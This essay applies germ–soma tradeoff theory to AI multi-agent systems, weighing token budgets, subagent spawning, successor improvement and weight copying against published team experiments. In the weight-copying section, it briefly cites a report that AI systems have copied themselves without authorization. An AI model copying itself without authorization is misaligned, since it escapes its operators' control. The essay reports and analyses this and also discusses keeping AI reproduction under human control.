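A *Volvox* colony reproduces by releasing daughter colonies. It is less obvious what would count as reproduction for a team of AI agents, and whether the tradeoff theory applies depends on the answer.

### Agents, subagents and their budgets

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as web search, in a loop until it finishes a task. A multi-agent system consists of several agents working together. A subagent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent or from a controlling program. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a multi-agent system in which a lead agent receives a user's question, plans the research and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches for information on one part of the question and sends its findings back.

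Context and cost both limit what agents can do. Each agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's system. The operator also pays for the tokens that all the agents use. Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

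We can take viability to be the work that keeps the system running and in use, such as recovering from errors and answering questions well enough that people keep paying. If the operator keeps or withdraws the system as a whole, its agents survive or end together, as the cells of a swimming colony do.

The agents may also be alike, as clonal cells are. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls a system *homogeneous* if all its agents run on the same model. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behavior, to a genome. It compares the agents' roles, such as planner or reviewer, to cell types. An agent's prompt, its written instructions, sets its role when it starts. The likeness has limits, since Anthropic's best-performing team of research agents used a larger model as leader and smaller ones as subagents.

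### Humans and AI as one individual

Biologists have compared AI with the parts of an organism, though usually on a larger scale than subagents. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *PNAS* in 2025 that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual. They imagine an AI that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

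Rainey and Hochberg mainly compare this to the eukaryotic cell, which arose when two different microbes merged, although it also sounds like germ and soma. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls such mergers egalitarian and contrasts them with fraternal transitions, in which relatives form a group. The germ–soma models describe fraternal transitions. They assume that each member could do either job and calculate how it should divide its effort. Humans and AI systems have different abilities from the start, so no single tradeoff curve describes both. Agents that run on the same AI model are closer to what the theory assumes.

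### When two jobs share a budget

A tradeoff exists only if the two jobs draw on one limited budget. Suppose an agent spends x tokens on viability and y on fecundity. If x + y cannot exceed a limit T, an agent already at the limit can do more of one job only by doing less of the other. But if each job has its own limit, the agent can do both in full and gains nothing by specializing.

A token limit on the whole team also makes the jobs compete. In that case we should compare teams that use the same number of tokens, rather than the same number of agents, because an operator can easily start more agents. The biological models compare groups of equal size because a colony's cell number is harder to change.

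The basic model requires more than a tradeoff. It multiplies viability by fecundity, which makes sense only if the system fails when either job is left undone. And for fecundity to resemble reproduction, something must pass to the agents or systems that come later. Three possible meanings of fecundity differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

### Starting further agents during a task

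Read most literally, an agent's fecundity is the number of agents it starts. Starting a subagent takes little from the parent agent, which has to write an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. If these instructions took 1,000 tokens, they would fill half a per cent of a 200,000-token context window. The subagent works in its own window, and the operator pays for its tokens. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also notes that starting an agent takes few resources and is reversible, unlike cell division.

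The two jobs share a budget if the operator caps the tokens for the whole task. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, which used up tokens without a matching benefit. But the lead agent can also answer without subagents. On Anthropic's internal test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent, so working alone was much worse on these questions but still had some success. For simple fact-finding, Anthropic's instructions are to use only one agent.

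Inheritance is even weaker. A subagent receives the model's weights and a task description, does the work and reports back. What it learned doesn't pass to the agents that handle the next user's question unless someone stores it. This all happens within the life of one system, so it resembles an embryo adding cells more than a colony producing daughters. In the terms used for volvocine algae, starting more agents is growth, which increases N rather than B.

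### Supplying what the next version keeps

Agents can also contribute to a later version of the system by producing training data, improving stored prompts or doing research on the model's successor. In a small example, Anthropic built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. The testing agent used tokens that it could have used to answer a user's question, while the benefit went to later agents.

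A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches a biological generation to one cycle of improving a model or agent. It also matches reproductive investment, explicitly as an analogy, to the search effort an agent allocates. Reproductive investment in this sense is close to the reproductive effort e in the volvocine models.

Some of this work may already be substantial. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure doesn't show how much of the code goes into later versions of Claude, or whether writing it left less capacity for users, as a tradeoff would require.

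Serving users and working on improvement compete if the operator has a fixed amount of computing capacity to divide between them, but not if research has separate funding that could not have paid for users' tasks. The scarce resource may also be human time. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. When reviewers already have more code than they can check, an agent that stops serving users to write more code gives up viability and adds little fecundity.

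The tradeoff can disappear when serving users also produces training data. An agent that answers users' questions leaves a record of what worked. If developers train the next version on that record, v and b rise together. Only improvement work that takes extra effort, such as testing tools, competes with serving users.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares the retraining of AI models to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. The soma cells of an animal with a separate germ line do not pass on what happens to them, but a subagent that never works on a successor can still shape it if developers keep the subagent's records, so on this reading the subagent is not fully sterile.

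The product VB fits less well, because a system that nobody improves can stay in service for a while. Rainey describes today's AI systems as having "persistence without descent"; they change through updates and do not produce offspring. Selection may still act on them. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that populations can undergo Darwinian evolution even if their members only persist. Where persistence is enough, a group with no fecundity does not have zero fitness, as VB would imply.

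A simple alternative to the product shows what this changes. Let V and B be averages per agent, and let

W = V(1 + gB),

where g is the proportional gain in the system's value if every agent worked full time on improvement. Without any improvement work, W equals V instead of zero. If a fraction x of the agents only improve the system and the rest only serve users, then

W = (1 − x)(1 + gx).

When g is 1 or less, the best value of x is zero, so no agent should work on improvement. When g is above 1, the best value is (g − 1)/(2g). This is one third when g = 3, and it approaches one half, the value in the basic model, as g grows.

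The paired-change proof also holds under this rule, so a convex curve still favours specialists whenever improvement is worth doing, but the jobs need not have equal numbers of specialists. If rivals improve quickly, users may leave a system that doesn't improve. Neglecting improvement would then eventually be fatal, and the product would be a better approximation.

### Copying model weights

Copying the weights looks most like biological reproduction, since it can produce a new system with everything the old one learned in training. It also removes the tradeoff, because the copied agent loses no weights and can keep working as before, while the operator pays for the storage, hardware and electricity. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, writes that reproducing AI devices requires "nothing more than transference of algorithms" from parent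 devices to offspring devices.

If viability v and copying rate b are each scaled to a maximum of 1, an agent can have v = 1 at every value of b. The graph of v against b is a horizontal line ending at (1, 1). An agent that is never copied gains no viability in return, so there is no reason for some agents to give up reproduction. Since there is no tradeoff, the question of whether it is convex or concave doesn't apply.

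A small cost to the agent hardly changes this. Suppose copying at the full rate takes a fraction c of its viability, so that

v = 1 − cb.

Using averages per agent, a team whose agents all copy at the full rate has W = 0.99 when c = 0.01. If half the agents never copy, W falls to 0.50. Under the product rule, every agent should copy at the full rate unless c is above one half. When c is below one half, making the curve convex between the same two ends does not help specialists, because a convex curve lies below the straight line and only its ends matter.

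Hardware may still be scarce. In a full data centre, each new copy has to replace something else. This limits how many agents can run, but copying an agent does not make it worse at its work.

The answer changes if agents have to copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that AI systems have been able to copy themselves without authorization, which they say is not yet a consequence of evolution. An agent that spent time and tokens finding a new host would have less left for other work. The size of this tradeoff would depend on how hard the copying was.

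Copying an organization can also take many resources, even when copying its software takes almost none. Schönfeldt argues in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that companies rarely replicate today because training people and transferring a structure take so many resources. AI agents could carry much of that structure to a new company, which would then hire and train people where it needed them. Schönfeldt presents these results as preliminary. In his scenario, most of the remaining work would seem to fall on the people who hire and train. Unlike the copied agents, they might have to choose between running the old company and building the new one.

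### Designed and evolved sterility

A subagent may be unable to reproduce in any of these ways. Its designers may give it no tool for starting agents, no permission to change stored prompts and no access to the weights, and they may discard its records. Such a subagent is sterile, but it became sterile in a different way than a soma cell does.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes evolutionary transitions in which group members lose their ancestors' capacity for independent reproduction. The soma of *Volvox* evolved from cells that both swam and reproduced, and it could spread because colonies with soma left more descendants. A search subagent need not have fertile ancestors. It gives up no offspring, so Hamilton's rule requires no minimum relatedness within the team, and a designer can combine agents that run on different models.

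Selection can still play a part when people control it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Developers who generated many team designs, tested them and built new ones from the best would be breeders. Sterile subagents could then become common without anyone planning them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become too evolvable.

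Developers may also make subagents sterile for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. A developer who followed this advice would restrict subagents even if that made the team less productive. Another might restrict them just to stop agents from starting 50 more for an easy question.

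The tradeoff model compares the fitness of finished arrangements, so we can use it to determine whether sterile subagents increase fitness, but not how they arose. The intermediate steps of evolution may not matter to a designer. For example, if a pair of agents gains only when both specialize, a designer can rewrite both prompts at once. Designers can also choose an arrangement that does not increase fitness, so the existence of sterile subagents is not evidence of a convex tradeoff.

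## What would make the tradeoff convex for AI subagents

Suppose the agents in a team can answer users' questions or improve the prompts and tools that later versions will use, and both jobs use the same limited supply of tokens. The tradeoff could be convex because an agent that does both jobs has to prepare for each, or because one job interferes with the other. Diminishing returns to tokens would tend to make it concave. Specialists may also have to pass work and information to each other, which would reduce the advantage of specializing whatever the shape of the tradeoff.

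### Preparing for two jobs

An agent often has to read a lot before it can do anything useful. It may need to read a codebase before it fixes a bug, and Anthropic tells its research agents to examine all the available tools first. Like the initial cost of reproduction in a volvocine cell, this set-up takes the same number of tokens whether the agent then does a little of the job or a lot. If an agent with a 200,000-token context window reads 20,000 tokens of code before starting, it has used a tenth of the window.

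Set-up favours specialists only if the two jobs need different preparation. If both jobs require reading the same 20,000 tokens of code, a generalist reads them once and has as many tokens left for the work as a specialist. This overlap may be common, because an agent that improves a tool and an agent that uses it both need to know how the tool works.

### Interference between jobs

Material from one job can distract an agent that is doing another in the same context window. An agent can avoid this by finishing one job, clearing its context and then starting the other. It sets up once for each job, as any generalist does. Like a cell that alternates between tasks, it can do this only if one of the jobs can wait.

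*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares how a damaged context affects a single agent and a team. Each question required linking four facts and had a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens. In the team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order, and another agent combined the results. The single agent did better when the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the context with random tokens, but the team was clearly ahead when they replaced 70 per cent.

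Irrelevant sentences on similar topics are closer to what another job would leave behind. Adding them hurt both systems and narrowed the single agent's lead, but did not reverse it. Each test involved only one question, so the results don't show how much two jobs would interfere with each other.

Jobs can also interfere with each other during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to search for information and to write answers from it. Both use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A single set shared by both roles did slightly better early in training, perhaps because what the model learned in one role helped in the other. Separate sets later overtook it, and their lead kept growing. The paper attributes this to less interference between the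 two objectives. But two sets also contain more trainable weights than one set of the same size, which could explain part of the gain.

### Diminishing returns to tokens

Several results suggest that extra tokens soon add little accuracy on a single problem. In Tran and Kiela's main experiment, which averaged over four models and two sets of questions, doubling a single agent's reasoning limit from 500 to 1,000 tokens raised its accuracy from 39.0 to 41.8 per cent. Raising the limit to 10,000 tokens brought accuracy to only 42.6 per cent. If output is proportional to effort^α, the returns exponent α is about 0.1 for the first increase and less than 0.01 for the second. These estimates are rough because the agents did not always use their full token limit.

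Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a similar pattern over hours of work. On a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours each, also 12 agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points.

These exponents would make the tradeoff extremely concave, but they measure how well an agent solves one problem. An agent that serves users can spend extra tokens on other users' questions instead. If it answers twice as many questions with twice the tokens, returns are linear, at least until it runs out of questions.

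Improving a tool may have diminishing returns, because an agent is likely to fix the worst faults first. Suppose it does (b = √e), while serving users has linear returns (v = 1 − e). The tradeoff is then v = 1 − b², the concave curve used earlier to find the thresholds for soma. If fitness is VB, some agents should serve users full-time when setting up improvement work takes more than a quarter of an agent's budget.

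### Two agents and two jobs

The following example combines setup and handoffs, using hypothetical numbers. Two agents each have 1 unit of effort. An agent uses s of it to set up each job, and a specialist also uses h for handoffs. An agent's output on a job is the effort it has left for that job, raised to the power α.

Each generalist sets up both jobs and divides the remaining 1 − 2s equally, so together they produce 2((1 − 2s)/2)^α of viability and the same amount of fecundity. A specialist sets up one job and has 1 − s − h left, so the pair produces (1 − s − h)^α of each. The specialists do better when

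2(1 − s − h)/(1 − 2s) > 2^(1/α).

They then produce more of both components, so the result doesn't depend on multiplying V by B. When h is zero, this is the condition v_max > 2v\* from the earlier section on concave curves.

With linear returns (α = 1), specialists do better when h is below s, because each specialist avoids one set-up but adds handoffs. With no handoff overhead (h = 0), specialists do better when s is above about 0.14 at α = 0.8, or above one third at α = 0.5. The table gives the value of h at which the two arrangements tie.

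| α | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | generalists always win | generalists always win | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | generalists always win | generalists always win | generalists always win | 0.20 |

Interference between jobs makes specialists more competitive. With α = 1 and s = 0.1, the limit on h rises from 0.10 to 0.18 if generalists lose a tenth of their remaining effort to interference.

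Unlike a volvocine colony, an operator could also give both budgets to one agent, which would set up each job once and have 1 − s left for each. If the jobs don't interfere, that agent produces as much as two specialists would without handoff overhead, and more than they would with it. So saving on set-up is a reason to use specialists only if something prevents one agent from doing all the work, such as a full context window or a deadline.

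### What handoffs cost

One disadvantage of a handoff is lost information. Tran and Kiela point out that an agent writes its messages from its own context, so by the data processing inequality, a message can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. An agent that used the full context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages. Real models don't use their context perfectly, which is why the team could outperform a single agent when the context was badly damaged.

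Handoffs can also fail when instructions are too vague. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. More detailed instructions reduce such mistakes but take more tokens to write and read.

Reading messages can take up most of a large team's budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates this for debates, in which agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading each other's. A debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

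KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. Here r is the fraction of the tokens in one independent attempt that the agent writes, with the prompt making up the rest. KT counts the agents' own answers, and the remaining term counts the messages they read. If r is one half and there are two rounds, five agents use as many tokens as 20 independent answers, and half of those tokens are messages. With ten agents the total is 65, and messages account for 69 per cent of it.

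The burden is smaller if agents report only to a leader, since the number of reports then grows in proportion to the team. Even so, team size has a limit. In tests of application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight members and then rose, while total token use kept increasing with team size.

### Comparing one agent with a team

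A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more tokens. This may be true of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, because such systems typically use far more tokens than single agents. In a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic's comparison shows that a team can be a good way to use more tokens, but not that dividing the work makes each token more productive.

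Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs, including one with specialized roles and one in which agents debated. Each team as a whole had the same limit on reasoning tokens as the single agent. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent's average accuracy was 41.8 per cent, while the teams ranged from 33.3 to 38.8. The gap narrowed with larger budgets, possibly because handoffs take up a smaller share of them. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6 per cent and the team with specialized roles 42.3. Teams had higher averages at 100 tokens, but the researchers discount this because neither the teams nor the single agent could reason usefully within that limit.

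Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found that the result also depends on what a team is compared with. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that drew several answers or had a matched budget. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), a debate among five agents looks better than a single answer, with 71.5 per cent correct against 67.0 per cent. But a majority vote on the five answers the agents gave before the debate was correct 74.7 per cent of the time. All five agents had the same question, so this is evidence about discussion, not about specialists.

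Teams can outperform single agents on tasks that divide naturally. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. Its members could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time.

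On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all the tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent.

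The gain on financial tasks is not clear evidence for specialists either. Agents that worked in parallel without communicating still scored 57 per cent higher than a single agent, so much of the gain didn't require a coordinator to divide the work. Kim and colleagues equalized the maximum number of steps but reported that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. Because all the designs had the same tools, specialization may not have reduced set-up much.

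Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. This threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results, so it is at best a rough guide. If it is right, teams should be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

Wang and colleagues found better results for teams whose members all did the same job. Ten agents shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it had scored, and the team's result was its members' best solution. On the machine-learning task, such teams averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Teams also did better on eight of the 12 tasks. Sharing information can therefore be worth the overhead, but these agents were generalists, so the result isn't evidence for specialization.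 On all four tasks tested at both sizes, average scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, though the researchers ran no more than five teams of each size.

### Generalist and specialist teams

Whether the tradeoff is convex depends on how a team of generalists compares with a team of specialists on the same budget. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It describes an experiment on difficult mathematics problems in which the researchers deleted the instructions that gave each agent a role but kept the same agents, order of turns and budget.

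All the agents gave their own final answers in at most 12 per cent of first rounds when they had roles, compared with at least 85 per cent when they didn't. The instructions had clearly produced specialists, but the team's first answer was no better. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer. It also doesn't measure how well the agents corrected the team's answer later.

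Giving an agent a professional label doesn't seem to help either. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that agents with professional labels did no better than agents with no role. Giving a role its own capability, such as a tool for examining the data, helped only when it constrained how the agents worked. We would expect this if a label doesn't change the agent's abilities or what it takes to set the agent up.

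In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used a search procedure to choose the role instructions for a team made up of a planner, an executor that took the actions, and a critic, all running on the same small model. The procedure repeatedly changed one role's prompt and tested the result, using the same total number of model calls as a search for the best single-agent prompt. The search produced detailed instructions for the executor but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty.

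The team then succeeded on 76.9 per cent of 134 test tasks and the single agent on 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. Searching for three prompts also left fewer calls for each one, so a larger search budget might have produced useful specialists.

Wang and colleagues tested a manager by replacing the forum with an agent that assigned work and collected reports. On all three tasks compared, managed teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. Because workers also had to wait for the manager and could not read each other's findings, we can't tell how much of the loss came from dividing the labour.

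### Specialists in a crowded kitchen

Specialists can also outperform generalists because generalists get in each other's way. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents make and deliver soup. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the soups they delivered, and were not language models.

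The researchers predicted specialization from how much faster the job goes when a second agent does all of it in parallel. They adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to calculate the speed-up as

S = 1/Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the share of time that step i takes and sᵢ is how many times faster that step becomes with a second agent. Suppose cooking takes 60 per cent of the time and there is only one pot. A second agent can double the speed of everything else, so S = 1/(0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25. With a second pot, and no other bottlenecks, S is 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues expected agents to specialize more when S was low.

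They scored specialization from 0, when both agents performed the same mix of actions, to 1, when their actions did not overlap. In the first experiment, they trained pairs in 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes. The average correlation between S and specialization was −0.486. Agents specialized more in kitchens with fewer pots and narrower passages, and when recipes had more ingredients.

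Agents also specialized more in larger kitchens, regardless of the bottlenecks. The second experiment therefore used only 5×5 kitchens with one or two pots. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and a statistical model based on S correctly classified 91 per cent of test cases as high or low specialization.

In their third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues increased the number of possible situations but kept the area agents could explore the same size. The agents again became more specialized. The researchers conclude that narrow roles are easier to learn, and that agents may adopt them even when generalists would in theory be faster. So if agents specialize during training, that doesn't prove specialists are more productive.

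The model assumes no penalty for switching tasks, so an agent working alone gains nothing by specializing. Two generalists lose time because they get in each other's way when both need the same pot or passage. Measuring each agent's tradeoff curve while it worked alone would miss this effect. Subagents could similarly block each other if several had to edit the same file or wait for the same human reviewer. The model also leaves out losses from handoffs, which would reduce the advantage of specializing.

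### How to measure the curve

These experiments all divide ordinary tasks such as answering questions, writing code or making soup, and none measured a viability–fecundity curve. A planner or a soup server doesn't give up any part in producing later agents, so the results are evidence about returns, set-up and handoffs, but not about sterility.

Researchers could measure the missing curve with agents that run on the same model and have equal token budgets. For viability, they could count how many tasks an agent completes from a long queue of users' requests. For fecundity, they could let the agent revise the system's stored prompts and tool descriptions, give the revised versions to a new team, and measure that team's improvement on tasks that nobody had used while making the changes.

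The controlling program should enforce the division of tokens, because Anthropic found that agents are poor judges of how much effort a task needs. Useful shares for improvement work would be 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100 per cent. The shares near the ends are important for detecting how many tokens set-up takes. If an agent that uses 5 per cent of its tokens for improvement completes fewer user tasks but improves nothing, that share is too small to get past set-up.

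Researchers could test a generalist in two ways to find out why it falls short. In the first, it would switch repeatedly between the jobs in a single context. In the second, it would finish one job and clear its context before starting the next. If it did better the second way, interference or repeated switching would be responsible. Any remaining shortfall would point to set-up work or accelerating returns, and giving the agent a prepared summary of what it needed to know would help separate the two.

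Individual agents' curves would not be enough, because a team's output may differ from the sum of its agents' contributions. Two agents could find the same fault in a tool, for example, and the second fix would add nothing. Researchers would therefore need to compare a team of generalists, several teams with different proportions of specialists, and a single agent, all with the same total token budget. The specialists' messages should count toward their team's budget.

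The experiment would need about 1,600 tasks per arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a completion rate of 50 per cent from one of 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Kim and colleagues used between 20 and 100 tasks per configuration.

A test of sterility would also have to span several versions of the system. Some teams would bar certain agents from improvement work, while others would let every agent do both jobs. The barred agents would be fully sterile only if successors did not learn from their records. Researchers could then compare how many user tasks each team and its successors completed in total. The comparison would also show whether neglecting improvement is fatal, as the product VB implies, or only makes the system less useful.
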